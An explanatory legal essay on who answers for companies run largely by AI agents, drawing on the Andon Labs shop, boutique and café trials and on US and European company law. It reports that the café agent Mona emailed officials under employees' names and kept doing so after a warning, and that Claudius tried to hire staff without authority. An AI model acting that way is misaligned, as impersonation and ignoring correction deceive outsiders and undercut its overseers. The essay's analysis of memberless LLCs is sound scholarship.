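# Legal accountability for companies and public agencies run largely by AI systems

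## What an AI-run organization is and what it means to hold one accountable

An AI-run organization is a company or public body in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems make most of the operating decisions, regardless of who formally holds office. The best-documented examples so far are small experiments with an office shop, a boutique and a café. Company law and administrative law rest on the assumption that people make the decisions. Someone approves a payment or refuses a permit, and a court or regulator can later summon that person and ask why. When software makes most of these decisions, the organization still has a registration, a bank account and directors, but the directors may be unable to explain what it did. This legal problem would be the same in a bank or a benefits agency as in the small experiments.

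Legislators have started to respond in opposite ways. Some bills would bar AI systems from serving as company directors, while proposals in Delaware and Argentina would create types of companies designed to be managed by AI.

### Degrees of AI operation

In an article on allAfrica, Rehana Cassim, a professor of company law at the University of South Africa, sorts the AI that boards use into three kinds. Assisted AI does administrative work, such as compiling agendas and drafting reports. Augmented AI analyses information and recommends a course of action, for instance on a merger, but the board makes the final decision. Autonomous AI decides and acts without constant human input. For example, a board might authorize a system to pick investments within set limits, monitor the markets and execute trades.

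In an AI-run organization, autonomous AI handles most of the operating decisions. An augmented system, which officially only makes recommendations, is autonomous in practice if a manager approves every recommendation without reading it. The same system can also set prices alone but need a human signature for purchases, so it makes more sense to classify individual decisions than whole companies.

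### Trials of AI-run businesses

Project Vend is an example of this mixture. In 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI systems, put a version of Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office, made up of a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for checkout. The AI agent (a system that pursues a goal by taking actions with software tools), called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers. People from Andon Labs filled the shelves and played the part of the wholesaler. The shop lost money. Claudius turned down $100 for a six-pack of soft drink that costs $15 online, directed customers' payments to an account that did not exist, and sold metal cubes below cost.

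The second phase went better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that newer models, better record-keeping tools and compulsory checks on prices and delivery times largely eliminated the loss-making weeks. Anthropic also added a second agent as "CEO", and gives it little of the credit. The AI chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper, with many of the same blind spots. (Anyone who hopes to supervise one AI system with another should note this.)

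People still supervised the agents and sometimes overrode them. Claudius could not access a payment interface, so it had to check with a person before each purchase. Staff intervened when the two agents were about to sign an onion-price contract that a 1958 US statute forbids. They intervened again when Claudius, which had no authority to employ anyone, tried to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. The overseers also had to take back control after Claudius announced that a member of staff had been elected the actual CEO.

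Andon Labs removed more of the human checks in 2026. It signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month for Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco, and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna made nearly all the decisions about the logo, interior, merchandise and hiring. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that humans signed the lease and helped with permits, and that Andon Labs formally employs and pays the staff.

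Accounts differ on how much of Andon Market Luna runs. The store's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the agent's own voice, says that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input, and takes harder problems to a "Board" of humans. This self-description deserves little weight alone. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who found that humans still rubber-stamp the decisions, and a clerk who feels that he is almost running the store while an AI keeps a checklist. But Luna approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop with no staff and forced it to close, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which draws on New York Times reporting. A human who reviewed those approvals carefully would presumably have refused a few.

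Reports also conflict on how much money the shop lost. Entrepreneur puts the loss at $62,000 after about four months, while SFGate found in September that the original $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, which would be a loss of $40,000.

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026, run by an AI agent called Mona that uses Google's Gemini. Mona arranged electricity and internet, obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, opened accounts with wholesalers and advertised for staff, according to AP's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026). It also ordered 6,000 napkins for the tiny café. By May, sales had passed $5,700, but less than $5,000 remained of a budget of more than $21,000, much of which had been spent on setting up. The café was still not making a profit in the autumn. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't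 turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that it had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days the fees for running the AI model matched or exceeded sales.

Swedish businesses deal with banks, suppliers and the state through BankID, a digital identification that an AI system cannot hold. tportal's *Kafićem u Stockholmu upravlja AI* reports that Mona, the AI system in Stockholm, chose suppliers that did not ask for BankID. For that reason, it signed a three-year electricity contract without comparing prices. People had to step in for the business registration and the tax filings, where Mona could not avoid BankID. When Mona applied for an alcohol licence, it emailed officials under the names of Andon Labs employees. After a warning it replied that it would stop, but soon afterwards it sent another message under a different employee's name.

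This is decent evidence that AI systems can take actions that bind other people before they can run a business well, but not good evidence that they can run one profitably. The AI systems running two loss-making shops have already signed contracts, hired staff and dealt with public authorities, and Luna has also dismissed an employee. So far a research company has backed all of these acts and monitored the logs. That may change, because in September 2026 Andon Labs announced Pion, an agent it designed to run any company autonomously, and opened a waiting list for outside users.

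### Persons, directors, officers and owners

A legal person is anything the law allows to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Human beings, whom lawyers call natural persons, are legal persons, and a company becomes one on the day it is registered. An AI system is not a legal person, so, as Cassim explains, it cannot own property, pay damages or appear before a court. The AI agent Luna told a Sherwood News reporter that it owned and operated Andon Market. Luna may well have operated the shop, but it could not legally have owned the shop or anything in it.

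A company cannot think or act by itself, so company law divides its decisions among people with different roles. The directors make up the board and are ultimately responsible for managing the company. They owe it duties of care and loyalty and must exercise their own judgment. The officers, such as the chief executive and the finance chief, run the business from day to day under powers the board gives them. The owners (shareholders, or "members" in a US limited liability company, or LLC) put in the money, usually choose the directors, and take the profit, but they need not manage anything. In a small firm, one person can hold all these roles.

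Under limited liability, if a company cannot pay its debts, its owners lose at most what they put in. Emrah Karakaya, an industrial economist at Stockholm's KTH, asked AP who would be to blame if a customer of the AI-run café got food poisoning. If, hypothetically, the café were a separate company with $5,000 left and no insurance, and the customer won $50,000 in court, the company would owe the whole sum but could pay only a tenth of it. The owners would owe nothing more unless they had done something wrong themselves. Limited liability has long encouraged people to invest, but it can also leave victims without full compensation when the company is the only party legally liable.

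### How an act becomes the company's act

A company acts only through others, so the law needs rules for deciding whose acts count as the company's own. Two main rules cover employees. First, an employee who signs a contract within the authority the company has given them binds the company, and an employee who only appears to have that authority because of how the company has presented them often does too. Second, an employer is generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even when the employer was not at fault.

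Tools are legally simpler than employees because they have no authority and commit no wrongs. If a cash register overcharges a customer, the shop has overcharged. AI agents fit awkwardly into this distinction because they do the work of employees but have the legal status of tools.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, Canada, held an airline responsible for wrong information given by its chatbot. A passenger whose grandmother had died asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It replied that he could claim the reduction after buying the ticket. The airline's actual policy, on another page of the same website, did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. It argued, among other things, that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected that argument and treated the chatbot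 as part of the airline's website. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate, and ordered it to compensate the passenger. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the tribunal's rejection of the airline's argument as authority on responsibility for automated agents.

The decision is a weak precedent because the tribunal handles small claims and does not bind the courts. The case was also easy, involving a solvent airline, its own website and a few hundred dollars. But the reasoning is persuasive, because otherwise any company could avoid responsibility by automating its conversations with customers. Responsibility may also extend beyond the company that uses the system. Blycha and colleagues also cite *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), in which a federal court in California let a claim proceed on the theory that the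 vendor of an AI screening tool had acted as the employer's agent.

*Moffatt* settles who pays, but nobody at the airline had to justify the decision to use that chatbot to serve customers. That hardly matters for a refund, but it matters a great deal when the harm is serious or the organization has no money.

### Accountability and control

Liability is therefore only part of accountability. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, regulator, parliament or board. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may then face consequences. Accountability is weaker if any of these parts is missing. Publishing a report on its use of AI, for example, does not make a company explain itself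 to any particular forum. New York City's MyCity chatbot told business owners that they could lawfully take a cut of their workers' tips, yet the city never had to defend that advice in court, as Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* notes. Journalists asked questions about the advice but could impose no consequence beyond embarrassment.

Bovens also distinguished the actors a forum might hold to account: the organization as a whole, the person at the top on behalf of everyone below, or each individual for their own part. Automation leaves corporate accountability largely intact, at least while the company has assets. Individual accountability is harder to keep because there may be no individual who made the decision, so legislators hold the person at the top accountable instead.

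Whether this works depends on whether those with formal control also have effective control. Formal control is the legal right to decide, which comes from a statute, an appointment or the company's documents. Effective control is the practical ability to know what the organization is doing, understand it, and change or stop it in time. Different people could hold the two long before AI. Company lawyers have dealt for generations with nominee directors, who hold the title while someone else makes the decisions. At Andon Market the startup seems to have kept both kinds of control, since its researchers review Luna's messages to the staff and it has promised to step in when necessary. An owner who bought the same software and left it unsupervised would keep only formal control.

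In *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, Artzt and deVadoss, a lawyer and an AI researcher, say a named human would need enough information, authority and time to stop or correct an action before it does harm. Cassim's argument implies that the person must also understand the system, because a director who cannot tell how it reached a recommendation cannot judge whether that recommendation serves the company. Under Bovens's definition, the person must also be exposed to a sanction.

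These conditions depend on one another. The employees whose names Mona put on its emails appeared to outsiders to have taken responsibility for an application, but they did not even know it existed. An officer who receives the full log of ten thousand decisions every morning has the information but no time to review it. A compliance manager may see and understand the problem by noon and still have no authority to switch the system off. Exposure to a sanction gives the officer a reason to insist on the other conditions. Without them, it only makes the officer a scapegoat for events they could not have prevented.

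### The dispute

One side holds that law can keep a human responsible for every organization. Cassim would bar directors from delegating their functions to autonomous AI, write ultimate human control into South Africa's Companies Act, and require each company to appoint an AI officer. Artzt and deVadoss accept that companies will delegate, but hold that whoever lets an agent act without prior human review takes on legal obligations by doing so. Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard draw on medieval English animal law, under which owners were responsible for their dogs. In their scheme, as Harvard Magazine describes it, if an AI system has an identifiable owner, that owner is responsible for the harm it does.

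The other side expects the human's role to become a formality, in which an officer can sign every declaration in good faith while knowing almost nothing about what they are signing. Some of the best support for this view comes from people who want the law to succeed. Weinstock, who is one of them, describes a person who gives a task to one agent, which divides it among thousands of others, until no human can easily work out who or what made any decision. Blycha and colleagues call the result a "legal attribution gap". Existing technical protocols can show that an agent existed and had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for what it did, and courts work through such questions slowly and after the fact.

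The disagreement is partly about money. A statute can require a company to name a responsible person, but giving that person the time, skill and power to overrule the system means paying for much of the human management that the company adopted the system to avoid. The two sides disagree about whether any legal duty is strong enough to make a company do so.

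## How software can control a company under existing company law

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that US law does not require a company to have any humans in its structure, though both sides of this dispute assume that every company has at least one. On his reading, a person can set up a company, hand its decisions to software and leave, and the company can go on owning property and making contracts with no humans in it. The software would act through the company, which is a legal person, without becoming one itself.

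Bayern started from the fact that a program can hold and send bitcoins without a bank account. Such a program could sell backup storage, collect the payments and rent its own servers. It could even run a network of vending machines by paying people to fill them. But it could not own the machines or sue a supplier, because only legal persons can. In 1986, before bitcoin existed, the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a corporation that belongs to nobody because it has bought back all its own shares.

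### Why Bayern chose the LLC

An ordinary US corporation is poorly suited to control by software. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* explains that a corporation's managers must be natural persons, while other kinds of firm may have legal persons as managers. The LLC is one such firm, and it has very little fixed structure. Its members decide who controls what in a private contract called an operating agreement, and Delaware's LLC statute declares a policy of giving such contracts the greatest possible effect. Bayern (2021) describes the result as something close to a contract that can act as a legal entity.

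A contract can also refer to things outside itself. The interest rate on a loan may follow a published index, for example, so that it changes without the lender and borrower agreeing each time. An operating agreement could likewise provide that the company will do whatever a certain program determines, as long as people can verify the program's output. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (Bayern, Burri and colleagues, 2017) calls this the "algorithm-agreement equivalence principle". The program can be as simple as a script that releases a payment when a parcel arrives.

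Bayern's *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) argues that an agreement to do whatever the software decides is not too vague for a court to enforce, because courts enforce much vaguer contracts and the drafter can always add detail.

### The zero-member LLC

Bayern's method has four steps:

1. A founder files the papers to form an LLC in some state and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which the company acts as the software determines.
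3. The founder transfers to the LLC the hardware the software runs on and any intellectual property rights in it.
4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the LLC with no members.

Suppose the software sells online storage. A customer who signs up the next day has a contract with the LLC and can sue the LLC if it loses the files. If the software does not respond to the summons, the customer wins by default. Bayern therefore suggests that the founder retain a lawyer in advance, authorized only to defend the LLC against lawsuits. The state can still regulate or dissolve the LLC.

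The founder may also be liable, because limited liability does not cover a person's own negligence. Bayern thinks a designer who released an unreasonably dangerous program would probably be liable with or without an LLC. The victim would still have to find the designer and prove fault.

Lynn LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) gives the result its usual name, "algorithmic entity," meaning a legal entity controlled by an algorithm, with no human controller. The definition depends on control, not membership, so a company with a human member could still qualify. Andon Market does not qualify, because the people at Andon Labs can overrule Luna. LoPucki, also a law professor, thinks human survival may depend on rejecting Bayern's premises.

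### Must an LLC without members dissolve?

The first three steps are fairly ordinary, and most of the argument is about the fourth. Legislators had a sensible reason to let an LLC go without members for a while. In Bayern's example, the last surviving parent in a family company dies, and the children have thirty days to choose whether to take over. The company may have no members during that time.

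State laws differ on whether, and for how long, an LLC can exist without members. More than twenty states base their LLC laws on a model statute, the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act (RULLCA), according to Bayern's *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (2019). Under RULLCA, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. New York allows 180 days, or another period that the operating agreement sets. Virginia has no default time limit and lets people form an LLC without members. New York requires an LLC to have at least one member when it is formed, under the section reproduced in Counsel Stack's *§ 203. Formation*.

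Bayern's argument works only if the time limits are defaults that a founder can change. RULLCA lists the rules that no operating agreement can override, and the 90-day limit is not among them. The official comment to the 2013 version describes the dissolution rules as defaults, except those on dissolution by a court or the state. On this reading, a founder could extend the 90 days indefinitely.

Matthew Scherer disputes this in a series of blog posts and in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). As Bayern quotes and summarizes him, Scherer relies heavily on statutory definitions. New York defines an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons", so in Scherer's view a company that loses its last member stops being an LLC. For the RULLCA states, he argues that the statutes of Florida, Washington and Wyoming recognize only LLCs managed by members or by managers, so a company with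 neither does not qualify. He also takes the New York statute's reference to a manager as "him or her" as a sign that the legislature wanted natural persons in ultimate control. His broader claim is that courts would reject a company without people as absurd.

Bayern has an answer to each point:

- New York's definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and a separate section of the same statute describes when an LLC can survive without members.
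- RULLCA defines a member-managed LLC as any LLC that is not manager-managed. Every LLC is therefore one or the other by definition, including one with no members.
- Companies have managed LLCs in New York for decades, so the pronouns cannot exclude everything that is not human.
- Dissolution does not end a company's existence. It starts a winding-up period, which can last for years and in which the company can still sue. Scherer quotes a 1934 New York ruling that a dissolved corporation cannot, but the state's highest court reversed that ruling in 1935.

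Bayern's argument is stronger on the wording of the law, but Scherer's is stronger on its purpose. A grace period for heirs is an odd basis for a company that will never have another owner, and a judge could well refuse to read "other period" as "forever". The argument about winding up is also weaker than Bayern suggests, because a company in that phase is supposed to pay its creditors and close. Bayern and colleagues themselves ask how far such a company could enter into new contracts.

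Bayern's 2019 essay cites no judgment on a memberless LLC run by software, and much of it predicts what a court would do. He expects a case to arise only after the company has been trading for some time. In his example, a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours learn that a robot is behind the company and sue. Bayern asks what a court would gain by dissolving it. The seller has no obvious right to keep the money and also recover the house, and the neighbours have suffered no legal wrong. He adds that lawyers once regarded single-owner companies as a loophole too, and courts came to accept them.

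Still, neighbours are about the weakest plaintiffs he could have chosen. A customer with an unpaid judgment would have suffered a real loss and would have good reason to argue that the founder's withdrawal was a sham. A court might then find it much harder to accept the withdrawal without close scrutiny.

### Two companies that own each other

Where the law requires an LLC to have a member, that member can be another company. In the cross-ownership version, the founder forms two LLCs and gives each an operating agreement that requires it to follow the software's decisions. The founder then makes each LLC a member of the other and withdraws from both. Each LLC still has a member, so the 90-day period never starts, even though neither has a human member.

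Delaware restricts a similar arrangement between corporations. A corporation cannot vote its own shares through another corporation it controls, because directors could use such votes to keep themselves in power. Bayern notes that the typical LLC statute has no such rule, and that neither LLC needs to vote anyway, since the software makes the decisions. A founder can also form the two companies in different states, which would make it harder for an opponent to obtain the documents.

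Bayern's other workaround keeps human members but leaves them unable to interfere with the software. He imagines an LLC with 1,000 members, mostly strangers to one another, who each accept a small payment to join. Any new business decision or change to the operating agreement needs 990 votes. The founder pays 20 members a little more to vote against everything. At most 980 can then vote in favour, so nothing can pass and the software carries on under the original agreement. Four people who support the project could achieve this more cheaply by requiring unanimity for any interference and contracting with one another not to interfere.

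This is his practical reply to Scherer. Even if every LLC needs a member, the requirement does not guarantee that a human decides anything. A court can dissolve an LLC whose members are deadlocked, but courts rarely do, and the members may have promised not to ask for dissolution.

An outsider might not notice that software controls a company. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act (RULLCA), a founder files a short certificate with the company's name, address and registered agent, and the operating agreement stays private. Bayern points out that a dishonest founder could name a false member. This may matter more for accountability than the correct reading of the statutes, because a regulator has little reason to ask who controls a company that looks normal on paper.

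### A member who has promised never to object

In a simpler hypothetical case, Ines is the only member of an LLC that rents out storage units. The operating agreement makes the software's decisions the company's decisions. Ines's consent is required only to amend the agreement. In return for $500 a year, she has signed a contract never to give that consent. One month the software starts locking out customers who have paid, and Ines wants to stop it.

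Whether she can depends partly on whom she made the promise to. If she made it to the founder, the founder can release her from it, and so still has a say over whether anything changes, despite holding no office and not appearing on any register.

If Ines made the promise to the LLC itself, breaking it would normally make her liable for damages, but her amendment would probably still be valid. She could consent to an amendment that puts her in charge, and then have the company drop its claim against her. Bayern calls an arrangement with one remaining founder "fragile" because a sole member can by default rewrite the agreement and take the company's gains.

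A careful drafter would therefore put the obstacle in the operating agreement. RULLCA allows an agreement to require an outsider's approval before it is amended, or to set some other condition, which might be a confirmation from the software. Ines could then not amend the agreement just by signing a new one. Her one remaining power would be a member's right to ask a court to dissolve the company for fraud, oppression or illegality, which RULLCA does not let an operating agreement remove. It is doubtful that a separate contract could remove that right either.

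On an ordinary day the software makes the decisions, and whoever can change the code has the most influence over the company. Bayern and colleagues make this point about programmers, who may be the only people with any real influence over such a company and yet have no formal role in it. Ines has a little formal control but almost no effective control. If nobody can change the code, the company is an algorithmic entity in LoPucki's sense, even though it has a human member on its books. Ines's membership would satisfy a law that only required every LLC to have a human member.

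### Why one permissive state is enough

Each US state has its own LLC statute, and founders can form an LLC in a state where they neither live nor do business. Under the internal-affairs rule, courts in other states apply the law of the place where a company was formed to questions about how it is organized, such as who its members are and who may make decisions for it. In *VantagePoint v. Examen* (2005), the Delaware Supreme Court described the rule as well established.

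Suppose a founder forms a memberless LLC in Virginia and it opens a shop in California. If someone argues in a California court that the company needs a member, the court would look to Virginia law. California law would still govern the wages the shop pays and the injuries it causes. If Virginia's courts accepted the structure, a founder anywhere in the country could use it, and a contrary ruling by California's courts on California LLCs would make little difference. (LoPucki expects competition between states for company registrations to make it harder for any of them to refuse.)

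Bayern limits this claim to current law. Legislatures could change the LLC statutes, and a state could probably require a company to have a responsible human before licensing it to trade there, since that regulates what the company does and not how it organizes itself. Reyes (2021) reports in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* that several states have instead changed their business law recently to accommodate companies that run entirely on computer code.

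### English, German and Swiss law

The US LLC was more flexible than any of the European company forms that Bayern and colleagues examined in 2017. Every UK company needs at least one director who is a natural person, so software cannot control an English company alone. The limited liability partnership (LLP), a hybrid of company and partnership, has no board and is easier for software to control. It needs two members, but both can be companies, and they can agree to treat the software's acts as the LLP's own. The members would still have to sign off the accounts.

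The paper also considers an LLP whose two members withdraw at the same moment. The statute makes a member personally liable for letting an LLP run for more than six months with fewer than two members, but here no member would be left to be liable. No rule dissolves the LLP automatically, but it would be unstable, because a creditor could ask a court to wind it up and the registrar could eventually strike it off for failing to file accounts. The paper reports no known litigation over either arrangement.

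German lawyers have debated the *Kein-Mann-GmbH*, a limited liability company (GmbH) without members, since 1915. A GmbH cannot be formed without a member, but it can lose its only member later, for instance by inheriting its own shares. Most scholars think it can then exist only for a transitional period before it dissolves. One of their main objections is that a company without members has no body that can make decisions. One reply is that software could now make them, but this answers the objection only if making decisions is all that German law requires of such a body. In any case, a GmbH's directors must be natural persons, so a human would still have to hold that office.

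Swiss law goes further in holding a human responsible for the software. A Swiss corporation or LLC needs at least one owner and one human in charge. The directors of a corporation may delegate management to other people, and are then liable only for choosing, instructing or monitoring those people badly. Courts might refuse that protection to a director who delegates to software, and treat the software's decisions as the director's own. This would give the director a strong incentive to monitor the software closely, but a shareholder could remove much of that incentive by agreeing to cover the director's losses.

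A Swiss foundation has no members, so it seems better suited to control by software. But it needs a lawful purpose and beneficiaries, and the government requires at least three human trustees and supervises the foundation permanently. It has the most outside supervision of the forms in the study.

A founder in Zurich or Munich might use a US LLC instead of any of these. Countries recognize each other's company forms on the assumption that they know what those forms are for. Bayern and colleagues could not say how far European countries would tolerate an LLC with no members, and they expected challenges both where the company is formed and wherever its acts have effects.

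## Laws that bar AI systems from legal personhood and company office

Many company laws require human directors. Delaware, the legal home of most large US public companies, requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person. Germany applies the same rule to the management board of a stock corporation. South Africa's Companies Act bars companies from serving as directors, so only humans can serve. Legislators mostly seem to have wanted to keep one company from sitting on another's board, but the rules also exclude software.

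UK law requires a company to have at least one human director, but the other directors can be companies, including a US LLC controlled by software. A UK board could therefore have one human director and two corporate directors that follow a program's instructions. The corporate directors would outvote the human two to one whenever they disagreed, so the program would control the board's decisions without being a director. Parliament voted in 2015 to ban most corporate directors, but ministers had not brought the ban into force a decade later.

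These rules determine who may sit on a board, not who makes its decisions. Elani Vogel, a manager at Loxton Forensics, argues in Bizcommunity's *King V and the Companies Act* that South African law also covers the decisions. A 1980 judgment held that a careful director may rely on information from others but must consider it and exercise independent judgment. Vogel concludes that directors cannot leave their decisions to an AI system. She also cites an article from the University of Fort Hare, which argues that directors may delegate only to natural or juristic persons, and an AI system is neither. Cassim wants Parliament to ban delegation to autonomous AI. On Vogel's reading it already has, though the 1980 judgment is weak authority for that because it concerned human advisers.

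### The state exclusion laws

An exclusion law declares that AI systems cannot be legal persons. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts twelve US states where legislators have introduced such bills since 2022. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted them. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026), a paper against AI personhood, still gave the number of states with exclusion laws as "at least four" in November.

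These laws change little in the short run. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) found that AI systems are legally objects everywhere the law has ruled on the matter. According to AI Frontiers, the laws mainly constrain judges who might otherwise recognize an AI system as a person in some future case.

Idaho passed the first of these laws in 2022, and AI was not its main concern. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), a law review article, opens with the sponsor, Representative Tammy Nichols, warning her colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. The statute, *Personhood Status* in the Idaho Code, denies personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects". It also preserves the status of companies and other entities that Idaho law recognized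 before July 1, 2022. That protection does not cover a type of company that a legislature creates later for AI management, so an Idaho court would have to decide whether the new form gave personhood to the company or to the AI.

North Dakota followed in 2023 with *House Bill No. 1361*, which excludes AI from the definition of "person" in the state's code. An earlier draft would also have barred the state from granting personhood to corporations and governmental entities, except existing ones.

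A 2024 Utah law bars government bodies from recognizing AI as a legal person, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* reports that bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copied the law's definitions and its list of eleven excluded categories, which includes atmospheric gases, astronomical objects and weather. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which litigates on behalf of animals, has challenged the Utah law as a breach of the separation of powers. The case was still pending when the article appeared in 2026.

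In Tennessee, by contrast, the sponsors did have companies in mind. In Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), Representative Michele Reneau and Senator Mark Pody complained about chatbots on election ballots, teenagers' attachments to AI companions and firms exploring AI "CEOs". Their original bill also defined "life" and "natural person". The Senate replaced the entire text with a clarification that "person" in the state code does not include AI, algorithms, software, hardware or machines, according to LegiList's *SB 837*. The final wording does not mention chief executives. The House passed the measure 93 to 2, and it became Public Chapter 781 in April 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849*. The law tracker kept by the firm Orrick still lists the wider definitions.

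Bills in other states have stalled or failed. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 to 2 in March 2026, but Oklahoma was not among the four states that AI Frontiers counted in September. Wisconsin's bill did not become law. In Kentucky, Representative Adrielle Camuel was only introducing her bill in September. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reported that the bill would confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it to avoid criminal liability.

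### The Ohio and Missouri bills

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would bar AI systems from serving as "any officer, director, manager, or similar role" in any legal entity and would void any such appointment. The Missouri General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 859* has the same clause, as does its companion bill in the Missouri House of Representatives, *HB 1769*, which revives a similar attempt from 2025.

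Neither state had enacted its bill by November 2026. Missouri's regular session ended in May, and the state does not appear in the September count. In Ohio, Representative Thad Claggett sponsors HB 469 and chairs the House technology committee. He told reporters in November that none of the committee's eight AI bills was ready for a vote, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*. One of the eight would prevent AI marriage, as HB 469 would, so it is presumably the same bill. Lawmakers had until mid-December to act.

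Both bills would also make the "owner or user who directed or employed" an AI system responsible for harm it causes, even when someone misuses it. Developers would be liable for defects. Owners would have to supervise any system that could affect people's welfare, property or safety, and poor supervision could count as negligence. Ohio's bill would void any attempt to hold the AI system itself liable. Missouri's slightly narrower wording would void attempts to shift blame "solely" onto the AI.

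Both bills define "owner" to include a corporation or any other legally recognized entity that operates the system, so neither requires a human to pay. If an LLC runs its own software, the LLC is the owner, and a victim can recover no more than the LLC has.

The bills would let courts "pierce the corporate veil", making the people or companies behind an entity pay its debts. Missouri's bill would allow this after significant harm in three situations: someone deliberately underfunded the entity to avoid paying damages, someone used the corporate structure to hide or deflect liability, or a parent company or key stakeholder directly controlled the AI while using layers of companies as a shield. Ohio's bill lists the same situations but words the rule as a protection, under which parent companies and key stakeholders owe nothing unless the plaintiff proves that one of the situations applies.

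These provisions could be useful for an ordinary subsidiary, but they work much less well for a zero-member LLC because it has no parent or current owner. A court would have to treat the departed founder as a "key stakeholder", a term that neither bill defines.

### Three test cases

An AI system can greatly influence a company with or without a title. The table shows how the rules apply to an AI system with a seat on the board, a human board that approves everything an AI system recommends, and an LLC whose operating agreement makes a program's decisions the company's own.

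| Rule | AI with a board seat | Board that always follows AI advice | LLC controlled by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware corporation law | Invalid | Only through directors' duties | Outside the rule |
| UK company law | Invalid, but a company run by software may hold a seat | Only through directors' duties | Outside the rule for LLPs, which have no board |
| Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee exclusion laws | Confirm that AI is not a person, with no separate rule on office | Not covered | Not covered |
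| Ohio HB 469 and Missouri SB 859 (not enacted) | Void | Owner's duty to supervise may apply | Unclear |

Suppose a Delaware corporation has four human directors and gives a fifth board seat to an AI system. The humans split evenly on whether to buy a warehouse, and the AI votes in favour. Delaware law already requires directors to be human, so the AI's vote does not count and the motion fails two to two. A law barring AI systems from company office would give the same result, which makes it mostly redundant for corporations. It could have more effect on LLCs, whose managers need not be human.

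Companies have announced AI board members several times. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong venture capital firm, said that it had put a program called VITAL on its board to assess biotechnology investments. VITAL was reported to have an equal vote, but it was not a director under Hong Kong law, and the firm later described it as an observer. In 2024 IHC, an Abu Dhabi holding company, appointed Aiden Insight as an AI board observer with no vote. In 2025 Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, announced that its system, SKAI, would be a voting board member. The fund can count SKAI's vote in its own meetings, but the announcement does not settle whether a court would count it after a close decision.

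These are weak examples of AI control. A system that speaks at board meetings a few times a year, and that human directors can ignore, has far less influence than Luna has at Andon Market without a board title.

Suppose a board of humans has approved 200 AI recommendations in a row. A ban on AI systems holding company office would not apply, because nobody has appointed the system to an office. The directors may have breached their duty to exercise independent judgment, and Vogel points out that in South Africa they would risk personal liability. But the approvals alone are weak evidence of a breach, since careful directors might also have approved all 200 if the recommendations were good. A plaintiff would need evidence of how the board reached its decisions, such as meeting records showing that it approved a merger in four minutes without asking a question.

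The supervision duty in the Ohio and Missouri bills might help here, because it concerns what the company does rather than who holds the title. But the duty falls on the AI system's owner, which in this case is the company, so the directors would be answerable only indirectly.

**An LLC controlled by software.** If Ines, the only member of the storage company in the earlier example, forms it in North Dakota, the exclusion law does not affect it. The state's definitions, as Counsel Stack reproduces them, exclude AI from "person" but include every "organization", and any LLC is an organization. The company is therefore a legal person, and the software that controls it is not and does not need to be. The same is true under the other three enacted laws. AI Frontiers also notes that these laws do not address whether non-persons can run a corporation, and suggests that someone might set up a corporation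 run this way and learn from the result.

The Ohio bill is harder to apply. Ines's lawyer would argue that the agreement appoints nobody, since it only refers to a program's output. A judge could reply that software which makes every decision has a "similar role" to a manager, whatever the agreement calls it. The judge's reading fits the bill's purpose better, but the remedy, striking out the clause, would put Ines in charge of a business she may know nothing about. In a company without members, it would leave nobody in charge. If the founder had formed the LLC in Virginia, the internal-affairs rule would also give an Ohio court a reason to apply Virginia's law on who may manage it.

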